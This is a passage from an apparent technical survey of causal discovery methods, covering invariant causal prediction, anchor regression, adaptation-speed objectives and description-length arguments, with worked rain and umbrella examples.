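With enough data, two subsets remain, and rainfall, the direct cause, is the only variable in both. The subset that includes the gauge remains because the gauge works the same way in both regions. A third region with a noisier gauge would eliminate that subset.

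If $S^*$ is the set of direct causes and $\hat{S}$ is the set that the method returns, then

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The proof relies on the hypothesis being true for $S^*$, which means a valid test keeps $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When $S^*$ is kept, the intersection of all the kept subsets contains only variables in $S^*$. Errors on other subsets then cannot add a false cause, so the number of subsets tested doesn't weaken the guarantee.

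Invariant causal prediction's guarantee limits the selection of false causes, but the method can still miss true ones. With data from a single environment, the empty set passes the test, so the method usually returns nothing. In simulations with 100 types of random linear model, it kept the rate of false selections at or below 5%, while the rate for every other method tested reached 40% or more in some settings. However, a method that exploits non-normal noise was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 54 of the settings, compared with 23 for invariant causal prediction.

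Peters and colleagues also applied the method to gene activity in yeast. The data cover 6,170 genes in 160 unmodified samples and 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. The unmodified samples formed one environment, and the deletion strains, except those held out to check predictions, formed the other. For each target gene, they preselected ten candidate causes and tested subsets of up to three. They counted a predicted cause as correct if deleting it moved the target's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its distribution in unmodified yeast.

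The method returned eight gene pairs that Peters and colleagues could check, and six were correct. A random pair would be correct 9.2% of the time, and no rival method got more than two of its top eight right. This is good evidence that invariance carries causal information in real data, though eight pairs is a small yield from 6,170 genes. At the significance level used, the chance of even one false pair should have been at most 1%, so the two errors mean that either some assumption failed (hidden causes are an obvious possibility) or the deletion data misclassified a true effect. With a separate requirement on model fit loosened, 9 of 21 pairs were correct.

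### Why direct causes are the safest predictors

Intersecting invariant subsets is a poor way to choose predictors if the aim is to predict. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, point out that the intersection contains no predictors when all environments are identical. They instead choose the invariant subset with the lowest error on validation data. In the river example, that means using both rainfall and the gauge, which halves the error. (Invariant risk minimization, from 2019, looks for invariant predictors among learned features instead of subsets of given variables.) However, a relation that was the same in every training environment may change in a new one, and the training data can't rule this out.

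If the new environment may involve any intervention on the predictors, however strong, then only the direct causes are safe. Let

$$Y = \beta^\top X + N$$

where $\beta$ is nonzero only for direct causes and $N$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose an intervention sets the predictors to the values $x$ and leaves the target's mechanism alone. The expected squared error of a linear predictor with coefficients $b$ is then

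$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - b^\top x)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\big((\beta - b)^\top x + N\big)^2\big] = \big((\beta - b)^\top x\big)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The cross term vanishes because $N$ has mean zero and does not depend on $x$, which comes from outside the system. If $b = \beta$, the error is $\sigma^2$ for every $x$. For any other $b$, choosing $x = t(\beta - b)$ makes the error $t^2\lVert\beta - b\rVert^4 + \sigma^2$, which grows without limit as $t$ grows. The causal coefficients are therefore the only ones with a bounded worst-case error.

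*Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits this uniqueness result to Nicolai Meinshausen. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved a related theorem that regression on any invariant subset minimizes the worst-case error over all test distributions in which that subset keeps its relation to the target.

In the river example, the predictor that averages rainfall and the gauge reading has an error of 0.5 in training, compared with 1 for the predictor that uses rainfall alone. If rainfall has variance 1 and the gauge jams at 10 units above its average, the averaging predictor's error rises to 26.25, while the rainfall predictor's error stays at 1.

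But the derivation allows interventions on every predictor. If only rainfall changes, the average of rainfall and the gauge reading has an error of 0.5 at any rainfall, and leaving out the gauge doubles the error. One could therefore drop only the effects of the target that interventions can act on directly, along with anything downstream of them. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) shows that this rule is optimal in the worst case when the interventions are strong enough. It is not always optimal, because a dropped variable may be very informative about the target and only weakly affected by the intervention.

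### Changed targets, hidden causes and mild shifts

The result also requires that the target's mechanism stays the same. If a dam upstream releases water and raises the river by $t$, the error of the rainfall predictor becomes $1 + t^2$, which is unbounded. Using the gauge reading as the river's level gives an error of 1 for every $t$, because the gauge still works. Here an effect of the target is a safer predictor than its cause. Bühlmann notes that when environments act directly on the target, invariant causal prediction will, with enough data and under faithfulness, reject every subset of predictors and return no causes rather than wrong ones.

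Hidden causes do damage in two ways. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use an example in which $H$ is hidden and $A$ is an observed outside influence, equal to −1 or +1 with equal probability:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

$H$ and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of the direct cause $X$ is 1, but regressing $Y$ on $X$ gives 1.67, because $H$ tends to be high when $X$ is high. With hidden causes, invariant causal prediction may also return indirect causes of the target instead of direct ones.

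The second problem is that $H$ may also shift. If it moves by $t$, the causal coefficient has an error of $5 + 4t^2$ and the regression coefficient an error of about $3.2 + 1.8t^2$, so the causal predictor is worse for every $t$. The causal predictor is the safe choice only when the interventions are on $X$. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues prove in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) that, for nonlinear models with hidden variables, the causal function minimizes the worst-case error if at least one of the possible interventions removes the hidden variable's influence on the predictors.

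Even when all the assumptions hold, protection against extreme interventions reduces accuracy under ordinary conditions. By definition, ordinary regression has the lowest average error on the training distribution, so the causal predictor can at best match it there. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often large shifts occur. For example, if the river gauge jams at 10 in fewer than about 2% of regions and otherwise works normally, the predictor that uses it has the lower average error, despite its very large worst-case error.

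The causal predictor can also do better on average if environments differ enough. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed a model in which the target affects another variable, and the strength of that effect varies randomly between environments. If the strength averages zero, regression on the pooled data does no better than the causal predictor on average over new environments, and usually does worse. Otherwise, the causal predictor is certain to do better only if the strength varies enough.

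### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed a compromise that guards against shifts up to a chosen size. It uses an anchor $A$, an observed variable that nothing else in the system affects, such as a label for the environment. Let $P_A$ denote the part of a quantity that is linearly predictable from $A$. When $A$ is an environment label, $P_A$ of the prediction error is the average error in each environment. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients $b$ that minimize

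$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ leaves a quantity unchanged. At $\gamma = 1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error. A larger $\gamma$ penalizes errors that vary with the anchor more heavily than other errors.

This loss is exactly equal to a worst-case error. Let $M$ be the matrix that records how strongly $A$ moves each variable, and let $v$ be a shift that replaces the influence of $A$. In a linear system, the loss equals the largest expected squared error over the set

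$$C^\gamma = \big\{ v : vv^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\, \mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\, M^\top \big\}$$

where $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. The set contains shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, up to about $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as far. To see why the two are equal, note that the prediction error in a linear system is a weighted sum of noise and shift, $w^\top(\varepsilon + v)$, with weights that depend on $b$. Its mean square is $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2] + (w^\top v)^2$. The first term is the part of the loss that has nothing to do with $A$, and the largest value of the second over $C^\gamma$ is the penalty.

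In the example with the hidden variable, the solution is $b = (\gamma + 4)/(\gamma + 2)$. It falls from 1.67 at $\gamma = 1$ towards the causal value of 1 as $\gamma$ grows. The table gives the expected squared error when an intervention shifts $X$ by a fixed amount. A shift of 1 gives the same error as the training data.

| Shift in $X$ | 1 | 1.8 | 2.24 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression ($b = 1.67$) | 3.67 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 14.33 | 47.67 |
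| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ ($b = 1.29$) | 4.10 | 4.28 | 4.43 | 6.06 | 12.18 |
| Causal coefficient ($b = 1$) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Ordinary regression predicts better than the causal coefficient for shifts up to 2, twice the training size. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ minimizes the worst-case error for shifts up to $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, and predicts better than the causal coefficient for shifts up to about 3.5.

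The anchor can act directly on the target or on hidden variables, in which case the guarantee also covers shifts in those variables. But the data then no longer determine the causal coefficients, so the most robust predictor need not be causal. Even when the anchor affects only the predictors, a large $\gamma$ is sure to recover the causal coefficients only if the anchor varies in at least as many independent ways as there are predictors. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives a two-environment example in which anchor regression fails to recover them no matter how large $\gamma$ is.

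Choosing $\gamma$ means forecasting how large future shifts will be. Bühlmann suggests leaving whole environments out of training and picking the $\gamma$ with the smallest worst-case error on them. If all the variables are normally distributed and there is one anchor, one can also aim for a low error in all but the most extreme 5% of anchor values, which gives $\gamma = 3.84$. No value of $\gamma$ protects against a shift in a direction the anchor never moved the training data, such as the shift caused by a gauge that jams for the first time after deployment.

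## Speed of adaptation as a training objective, 2019 to 2021

Invariant causal prediction and anchor regression are methods for finding predictors that need little or no correction after a shift. A complementary approach is to let a model adapt to the shift and measure how quickly it does so. In the wet-season example, the causal factorization needed one number corrected, while the reverse factorization needed three. Bengio and colleagues turned this difference into a training objective in 2019. The objective requires examples from before and after a shift, but not knowledge of which mechanism changed. It also connects back to description length, because the loss accumulated during adaptation is the length of a code for the new data.

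### The meta-transfer objective

Suppose that $A$ causes $B$, but the learner does not know this. It keeps two models of the joint distribution, $P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$ and $P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$, with separate parameters for each of the four factors. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fit both models to a large sample from a training distribution. They now predict equally well.
2. Change one mechanism to get a new distribution, the transfer distribution.
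3. Show both models the same few examples from it. Before each gradient step, record the probability that each model gives to the examples it is about to learn from.
4. Multiply the recorded probabilities to get each model's online likelihood, $L_1$ for $A \to B$ and $L_2$ for $B \to A$.
5. Move the belief about the causal direction towards the model with the higher online likelihood. Then restore the fitted parameters and repeat from step 2.

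Each pass through steps 2 to 5 is an episode. The procedure is a form of meta-learning, in which an inner loop learns parameters and an outer loop learns something about how to learn, here the direction of the causal arrow.

A single number $g$ represents the belief. The sigmoid function $s(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ converts it into the probability that $A$ causes $B$, and the loss for one episode is

$$R = -\log\big[s(g)\,L_1 + (1 - s(g))\,L_2\big]$$

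Here one of the two models has to account for all the examples in an episode, whereas in an ordinary mixture model each example may come from a different component.

To find the gradient, let $M$ be the expression in square brackets. The derivative of $s(g)$ is $s(g)(1-s(g))$, so

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial g} = -\frac{s(g)\,(1-s(g))\,(L_1 - L_2)}{M} = s(g) - \frac{s(g)\,L_1}{M}$$

By Bayes's rule, the last fraction is the probability of $A \to B$ after the episode. Its odds are the old odds, $e^g$, times $L_1/L_2$. Its log odds are therefore $g + D$, where $D = \log L_1 - \log L_2$, and

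$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial g} = s(g) - s(g + D)$$

Gradient descent subtracts this gradient from $g$, so the belief in $A \to B$ grows whenever that model had the higher online likelihood. For example, if $g = 0$ and $D = 2$, the gradient is 0.50 − 0.88 = −0.38.

Bengio and colleagues also state that the belief converges to certainty in $A \to B$ whenever $\log L_1$ is larger than $\log L_2$ on average. This is true if $L_1$ is larger in every episode, but not in general. Suppose $L_1$ is eight times $L_2$ in half of the episodes and a quarter of $L_2$ in the other half. Then $\log L_1$ is larger on average, but the average gradient is zero at $s(g) \approx 0.6$, so the belief settles there. Their proof relies on the assumption that $L_2$ never exceeds $M$, which is false whenever $L_1$ is the smaller of the two. The belief converges to certainty only if the average of $L_2/L_1$ is at most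 1, which is a stricter condition.

### Zero gradients and the parameter count

The argument that the causal model should adapt faster starts from a result proved by Bengio and colleagues. If a factor of the model conditions on the right causes, matches the training distribution perfectly, and represents a mechanism that the shift left unchanged, then the average gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to its parameters is zero on the transfer distribution. The proof uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1. The derivative of a log-probability is the derivative of the probability divided by the probability. Because the factor equals the true conditional distribution, averaging over outcomes multiplies each term by that same probability and cancels the division. This leaves the derivative of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1.

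We can check this on the wet season, with each probability $p$ stored as its log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. In the causal model, the average gradient is 0.30 for the probability of rain and zero for both umbrella parameters. In the reverse model, it is 0.24 for the probability of umbrellas, 0.08 for rain on umbrella days and 0.04 for rain on other days. The zeros are averages, so individual days still change the correct parameters slightly.

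After a change in $P(A)$, only the parameters with nonzero gradients have to change. As in the rain example, there are $N-1$ of these in the causal model and $N^2-1$ in the reverse model (9 and 99 for ten values). The number of examples needed to learn a model grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, so Bengio and colleagues expect the causal model to need far fewer examples.

The last step in the argument is the weak one, because results that link sample size to parameter count apply to learning a model from scratch, whereas here gradient descent starts from a good solution and takes a few steps.

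### Fast adaptation as a short code

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, describe a way to compress data with a learning algorithm and without ever writing down the model. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained model. The sender encodes the first item with the model's current predictions, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their copies on that item, which keeps the copies identical, and go on to the next. The total length is

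$$L_{\text{preq}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 P(x_t;\, \theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the state of the parameters after training on the first $t-1$ items. This is prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential". Blier and Ollivier trace it to work by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984, while *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) credits a paper by Jorma Rissanen from the same year.

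The prequential code works well for neural networks. Listing the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits takes 199 kilobits without a model. Blier and Ollivier needed only 4.1 kilobits with a prequential code. A code based on a distribution over weights, the kind COMIC uses to infer causal direction, needed about 22 kilobits, and writing down the weights of a trained network at ordinary precision took more than 8,600.

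The sum in this formula is also the loss that the meta-transfer objective accumulates. If sender and receiver both start with the fitted model of the original distribution, transmitting an episode takes $-\log_2 L_1$ bits with the causal model, which is $D/\ln 2$ fewer than with the reverse model. A model that adapts faster therefore gives a shorter description of the new data. In *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks*, Bornschein, Chiappa and colleagues (2021) use prequential code length to score causal graphs and discuss this connection with speed of adaptation.

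Bengio and colleagues call the accumulated loss "regret". Yang and colleagues use the word as coding theory does, to mean the code length minus the length of the same data under the final model. The distinction matters little here, because the models in both directions can represent any joint distribution and so approach the same final loss. According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), the area between a learning curve and its final level estimates the description length of the final model. Since both of our models start out fitted, the area estimates the length of the correction instead.

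In the wet season, both models of the original town use 0.28 more bits a day than necessary before any update. The excess is equal because each kind of day has the same probability under both models. After one step of size 1 along the average gradient, the excess is 0.16 bits a day for the causal model and 0.19 for the reverse model. The signal consists entirely of differences like this one, which fade once both models have adapted.

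However, whether the code is short depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose each model keeps a running count of all days, old and new, and calculates its probabilities from the counts. The counts cancel as they did for the 100 days of records, so both models predict every new day identically and $D$ is exactly zero. A more sophisticated learner could store the reverse factorization, convert it with Bayes's rule, correct the one number that changed and convert it back. The objective can detect the causal direction because gradient descent does neither. This agrees with the theory from 2008, in which a perfect compressor finds no difference between the directions in the data alone. The result therefore supports the claim that brevity favours causal structure, but only for learners that update each factor separately.

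### Experiments with two variables

In the main experiment, Bengio and colleagues used variables with ten values each. They drew 100 training distributions at random and 100 transfer distributions for each, for 10,000 runs in total. Each transfer distribution had a new $P(A)$ but kept the old $P(B \mid A)$. After each update, they measured the log-likelihood on 10,000 further examples from the transfer distribution. The causal model adapted faster than the other model. The gap was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples and eventually closed, so many short episodes are more informative than a few long ones.

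When they trained the belief as well, it rose from 0.5 to about 1 within 500 episodes, whether the variables had ten possible values or 100. Each episode had two gradient steps, each on ten examples. The method also found the right direction when small neural networks represented the factors, when a random curve related two continuous variables, and when the variables were normally distributed vectors. A version with a separate belief for each possible arrow leads to methods for larger graphs.

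These results are consistent, but the intervention changed the cause in every experiment. The parameter count favours the causal model most in that case, and there is no reason to expect the cause to have changed when the target of the intervention is unknown.

The last experiment asked whether the objective can also find the variables. The learner did not observe $A$ and $B$ but two mixtures of them, produced by a rotation of 45 degrees. An encoder rotated the observations again, by an angle that the learner had to choose, and produced coordinates $U$ and $V$. If the two rotations add up to $\theta$, then

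$$U = \cos(\theta)\,A - \sin(\theta)\,B \qquad V = \sin(\theta)\,A + \cos(\theta)\,B$$

At $\theta = 0$ the encoder recovers $A$ and $B$, and at 90 degrees it recovers them in the opposite order, one with its sign flipped. At angles between these, both coordinates mix cause and effect, so a change in $P(A)$ generally changes both factors of either model. Bengio and colleagues trained the angle and the belief about causal direction together on the same kind of loss. Over 1,000 episodes, the angle converged to a correct value and the belief moved towards the matching direction.

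The learned coordinates are a disentangled representation, and the training signal came entirely from distribution shift. But the encoder had only one adjustable number, while an encoder for camera images may have millions. Bengio and colleagues describe their setup as the simplest possible case. The score also differed from the one above because they fitted the distribution of each single variable separately and used the finished fit at every step, so only the conditional factors had to adapt. The total is therefore not the length of a code that a receiver could decode.

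### Distance in parameter space

The parameter count does not explain the speed of gradient descent, according to Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*. Standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent typically do not involve the number of parameters. If the loss is convex and no gradient is longer than $G$, then after $T$ steps of size $c/\sqrt{T}$ the average of the parameters along the way has an expected excess loss of at most

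$$\frac{\lVert\theta_0 - \theta^*\rVert^2 / c + c\,G^2}{2\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta^*$ is the nearest optimum for the new distribution. For variables with finitely many values, $G$ is 2 in both directions. The bounds therefore differ only in the squared distance that the parameters have to travel, which we can call $\delta$. A smaller upper bound does not prove that a model learns faster, so Le Priol and colleagues also checked in simulations that the loss after 100 steps correlates with $\delta$.

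They measure distance between score vectors. The score vector of a distribution lists the logarithms of its probabilities, shifted so that they add up to zero. If the variables take $K$ values each and the intervention changes $P(\text{cause})$, they prove that

$$\delta_{\text{anticausal}} \geq K\,\delta_{\text{causal}}$$

The umbrella example shows where the factor $K$ comes from. By Bayes's rule, the log odds of rain on an umbrella day are the overall log odds of rain plus a term that depends only on how people respond to rain. The wet season raises the overall log odds by 1.25, so it raises the log odds by the same amount on days with umbrellas and on days without. The causal model needs only the one change to the overall log odds, a squared distance of 1.57. The reverse model needs that change twice, plus an adjustment to the frequency of umbrellas, for a total of 4.11, or 2.6 times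 as much. If the effect has $K$ possible values, the reverse model needs the same correction $K$ times.

For interventions on the cause, comparing distances and counting parameters lead to similar conclusions. They lead to different ones when the intervention changes the effect's distribution for only one value of the cause, as when people change their habits on rainy days but not on dry ones. If the cause and the effect each have 20 possible values, the causal model has 19 free numbers to relearn and the reverse model has up to 399, so by parameter count the causal model should have a large advantage. But the two distances are about equal, and in simulations Le Priol and colleagues found at most a slight advantage for the causal model.

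### When the wrong direction adapts faster

Now suppose a hard intervention on the effect, such as the town taking over the umbrellas. The effect gets a new distribution that no longer depends on the cause. Let $z^*$ be the score vector of this new distribution. Le Priol and colleagues prove that

$$\delta_{\text{causal}} - \delta_{\text{anticausal}} = (K-1)\big(\lVert z^* - c\rVert^2 - r^2\big)$$

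where the point $c$ and the radius $r$ depend only on the original distribution. Specifically, $c$ is the sum of the effect's score vectors for each value of the cause, minus its overall score vector, divided by $K-1$. The causal model has less far to travel if $z^*$ lies inside a ball of radius $r$ around $c$. If $z^*$ lies outside the ball, the wrong model does.

Both models have to unlearn the dependence between the variables, and part of the distance they must move to do so is the same. But the causal model must also move all $K$ of its conditional distributions to the effect's new distribution, whereas the reverse model stores the effect's distribution only once. This puts the causal model at a disadvantage if the new distribution is extreme.

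We can compute both distances for a town that opens its umbrellas at random on a fixed share of days. These are squared distances in log odds:

| Share of days with umbrellas | 10% | 34% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain causes umbrellas | 19.3 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 11.1 | 19.3 |
| Umbrellas cause rain | 12.0 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 11.9 | 17.8 |

The correct model is closer only if the share is between about 43% and 83%. At 34%, umbrellas are exactly as common as they were before the intervention, so the reverse model already has one parameter right and is closer.

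Le Priol and colleagues then measured the speeds with 20 values per variable and 100 original distributions, applying one intervention of each kind to each distribution. They tuned each model's learning rate for the best likelihood after 100 examples. They generated the original distributions in two ways. The "dense" method draws every probability vector uniformly, as Bengio and colleagues did. The "sparse" method makes the effect nearly certain for each value of the cause.

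| | Cause changed | Effect changed | Five of each, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Causal model clearly faster | Reverse model faster | Causal model faster |
| Sparse | Causal model slightly faster | No consistent difference | No clear difference |

In the dense case, the reverse model adapts faster than the causal model, which is a counterexample to the hypothesis that the causal model always adapts fastest. This case uses the most standard kind of intervention, has no hidden variables, and starts from a perfectly fitted model.

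The contrast between the rows also raises a doubt about the earlier experiments. Under dense sampling, the effect's distribution is an average of many random vectors, which makes it more even than the cause's. One can therefore guess the causal direction from a single distribution by picking the more even variable as the effect. Le Priol and colleagues estimate that this guess is wrong only about once in 1,000 cases for variables with ten values. The same difference in evenness decided the stochastic complexity score for the rain records. Bengio and colleagues also found that the causal model fitted the original training data faster, before any shift had occurred. Some of its speed advantage may therefore come from how they sampled the distributions, since the advantage is small under sparse sampling, which treats the two variables symmetrically.

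Results were similar for normally distributed variables. With linearly related ten-dimensional vectors, the causal model adapted slightly faster after interventions on the cause, and the two models adapted equally fast after interventions on the effect.

When interventions are mixed, the causal model's advantage depends on the size of the losses. In the dense case, the model gains more from changes in the cause than it loses from changes in the effect, so it keeps its advantage on average. In the sparse case, an intervention on the effect produces outcomes to which the old model assigned almost no probability. The resulting losses are about ten times larger than those after an intervention on the cause, and they obscure the useful signal.

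Even if the causal model adapts faster on average, that might not be enough for the original objective, because the probability it learns for the correct direction can settle below 1 when some episodes favour the wrong one. The robust finding, that a causal model has less to relearn when a cause changes, is thus narrower than the original hypothesis. Using it to find the causal direction requires some idea of which variable changed, which Le Priol and colleagues suggest inferring too.

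### Replacing adaptation by generalization loss

Adaptation is also slow to compute, because every episode involves retraining both models. Li, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations*, skip the retraining. They fit only the conditional models $P(B \mid A)$ and $P(A \mid B)$ to the training distribution and measure how much worse each one does on the transfer distribution:

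$$S = \big(\text{rise in loss of } P(A \mid B)\big) - \big(\text{rise in loss of } P(B \mid A)\big)$$

If $S$ is positive, the method's answer is that $A$ causes $B$. In the wet season, the umbrella model's loss does not rise, while the reverse model's loss rises by 0.14 bits a day, so the answer is correct.

With ten values per variable, this method was correct in all 100 runs after 3 iterations and 5 milliseconds, while the adaptation method took 33 iterations and 165 milliseconds. In the rotation experiment, it found the correct angle in 34 seconds instead of 319. Li and colleagues also constructed a case in which an intervention on the cause makes the adaptation method give the wrong answer. They represented $P(A)$ as a mixture with 200 hidden components, which gradient descent adjusts slowly, and the causal model then adapted more slowly than the reverse one. The theorem with the factor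 $K$ does not cover this parametrization. Their own score does not use $P(A)$, so it was still correct.

This saving can lead the method to the wrong cause. Before any retraining, each outcome has the same probability under both complete models, so their total losses rise by the same amount. $S$ must therefore equal the rise in the loss of $P(A)$ minus the rise in the loss of $P(B)$, which means the method picks as the cause whichever variable has become harder to predict on its own. In the wet season, these rises are 0.37 bits for rain and 0.23 for umbrellas, so the method picks rain. When the town opens umbrellas by coin toss, they are 0 and 0.15, so the method concludes that umbrellas cause rain.

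Li and colleagues exclude the coin toss by assuming that $P(B \mid A)$ never changes, but the score can fail even under that assumption. In their counterexample, an intervention lowers the probability of one of the cause's two values from 0.4 to 0.2, which makes the cause more predictable, and $S$ is −0.086. In their simulations, the negative scores were all close to zero, so they suggest ignoring small scores.

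They also tested the method on real measurements of altitude and temperature. It chose altitude as the cause in all 1,000 runs. When they added noise with the same standard deviation as the data, accuracy fell to 96%, and with five times as much noise it fell to 64%. The test covered only one pair of variables, and they created the shift by sorting the records by altitude, so the cause was changed by design.

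## Learning causal graphs when few mechanisms change, from 2019

The methods for pairs of variables failed mostly when the change affected a different variable from the one they assumed. Tian and Pearl (2001), in *Causal Discovery from Changes*, studied systems in which one mechanism changes while the graph and the other mechanisms stay the same. They proved that if we know the Markov equivalence class and which variable's mechanism changed, comparing the distributions before and after the change gives the direction of every arrow into or out of that variable.

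*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) credits them as the first to consider mechanism changes. They trace the idea to the economist Kevin Hoover, who in 1990 tried to infer the direction of influence between variables such as employment and money supply from the effects of sudden economic changes like tax reforms.

The proof compares two graphs from the same class in which the changed variable has different causes. Changing its mechanism in the true graph multiplies each joint probability by the ratio of the new mechanism to the old one. This ratio depends only on the variable and its true causes. The other graph would have to produce the same ratio from a different set of variables, which happens only by coincidence.

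The earlier chain, clouds → rain → umbrellas, is one of three graphs in its equivalence class. If clouds start to bring rain more often, the mechanism of rain has changed. Each of the three graphs gives rain a different set of causes (clouds, umbrellas or nothing), so only the true graph fits. If people's umbrella habits change instead, we learn that rain causes umbrellas, but the direction between clouds and rain remains unknown.

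### Interventions on unknown variables

Tian and Pearl took the changed variable as known. Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions*, dropped this assumption and extended the meta-transfer objective to larger graphs. Their learner keeps a probability for each possible arrow and a small neural network for each variable, which predicts the variable from its supposed causes. They assume that the learner observes every variable, that each variable has finitely many values, and that each intervention changes one mechanism. The procedure is as follows:

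1. Sample graphs according to the arrow probabilities, and train the networks on data without interventions.
2. An outside process changes one mechanism. Guess that the changed variable is the one whose predictions have deteriorated most on a few new examples.
3. Sample more graphs and score how well each one predicts the other variables in the new data.
4. Raise the probabilities of arrows that improved the predictions, lower those of arrows that made them worse, undo the intervention and repeat.

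Step 3 has to leave the guessed variable out of the score, because the two directions would tie before any retraining if the score covered all the variables. If the town opens umbrellas by coin toss and we leave umbrellas out of the score, predicting rain from umbrellas with the old model takes 1.54 bits a day, while predicting rain without them takes 0.88. The arrow from umbrellas to rain therefore becomes less probable. Li and colleagues' score gave the wrong direction under this same intervention.

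The guess in step 2 is less reliable. With two variables and arrow probabilities of one half, the guess is always the variable that has become harder to predict on its own. This is right for the wet season and the coin toss, but it would be wrong in Li and colleagues' counterexample, where the intervention makes the cause more predictable.

Ke and colleagues report that the method compared well with its rivals at recovering synthetic graphs, and that it did as well when it had to guess which variable had changed as when it was told. When part of the graph was given, the method could fill in the rest for graphs of about 50 variables. They have no proof that it finds the true graph.

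### The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis

Ke and colleagues justify assuming one change at a time by arguing that no single agent could plausibly coordinate an intervention on many parts of a realistic system. In 2021, Schölkopf and colleagues stated the more general sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small distribution changes tend to be sparse or local in the causal factorization and so "should usually not affect all factors simultaneously".

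The principle of independent causal mechanisms implies that mechanisms can change separately, but not that changes are rare. Suppose that each of ten mechanisms differs between two countries with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The principle holds, yet all ten differ about 60% of the time. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis adds the claim that usually only a few mechanisms change.

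The words "small", "tend" and "usually" make this claim hard to refute. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, use a more precise version, in which at least one mechanism changes but not all do. This is a weak form of sparsity, since it allows nine out of ten mechanisms to change.

Changing a few mechanisms can alter the distributions of many variables. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) shows that changing the mechanism of one gene can shift the average activity of many downstream genes. Counting the variables whose distributions changed can therefore greatly overstate how many mechanisms changed.

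### Why shared mechanisms shorten the code

Sparse changes connect description length to interventions, because a code has to describe a mechanism only once if several environments share it. In the umbrella example, suppose we have 1,000 days of records from the original town and 1,000 from the wet season. If a parameter estimated from $n$ records takes $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits, separate parameters for the two environments take 4.98 bits each, while a single shared parameter takes 5.48 bits.

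In the causal direction, the probability of rain needs a separate parameter for each environment, but the two umbrella parameters are shared:

$$2 \times 4.98 + 2 \times 5.48 = 20.9 \text{ bits}$$

In the reverse direction, all three parameters differ between the environments, so the code needs six separate ones, or 29.9 bits. Here are the parameter costs for other changes:

| What differs between environments | Rain causes umbrellas | Umbrellas cause rain | Bits saved |
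|---|---|---|---|
| Only one environment | 14.9 | 14.9 | 0 |
| Probability of rain | 20.9 | 29.9 | 9.0 |
| Umbrella habits | 25.4 | 29.9 | 4.5 |
| Both | 29.9 | 29.9 | 0 |

Under a brevity prior, a saving of 9 bits means odds of about 500 to 1 in favour of the causal direction. These odds are slightly too high, because the reverse model has two more adjustable parameters and can use them to fit chance differences between the two sets of records. This typically shortens its code by about 1.4 bits, which lowers the odds to about 180 to 1. The numbers are invented, and the number of bits per parameter is an approximation that leaves out constants. Still, the correct direction has the shorter code even when umbrella habits change, the case in which the correct model often adapted more slowly.

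This result requires both interventions and a preference for short descriptions. The two causal directions score equally on data from one environment, so interventions are needed to tell them apart. Even with a second environment, the reverse model fits the data as well as the causal model does, so ruling it out also requires comparing the lengths of their descriptions.

Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025) make the same point more generally in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*. If we don't know which mechanisms changed, any new environment could result from changing all of them, so we cannot identify the graph from the data beyond its equivalence class. They propose choosing the program with the shortest total code, including the code for the model. They also prove that storing each distinct mechanism once and pointing to it from every environment takes fewer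 bits than storing a copy for each environment, if there are few distinct mechanisms.

In one simulation, ten environments had ten records each, and the distribution of the cause took two, four or seven forms across them. Minimizing the misfit alone selected the true number of mechanisms or more. Minimizing the total code length selected a simpler model, sometimes with too few mechanisms, and the number selected rose with more data. Preferring short descriptions can therefore make shifts look sparser than they are.

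Wendong and colleagues call the arrows of the shortest program "algorithmic causality", a property of the selected program that depends on the description language. They do not claim that the program reveals the true causes. They also concede that with unlimited data, their criterion reduces to choosing the best fit, and the directions tie again. In the umbrella example, a million days from each town would raise the saving to only 19 bits, out of a total code of about 2.8 million bits.

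### Counting changed mechanisms

Perry and colleagues use a count instead of a code. For a candidate graph $G$ over $d$ variables, their Mechanism Shift Score is

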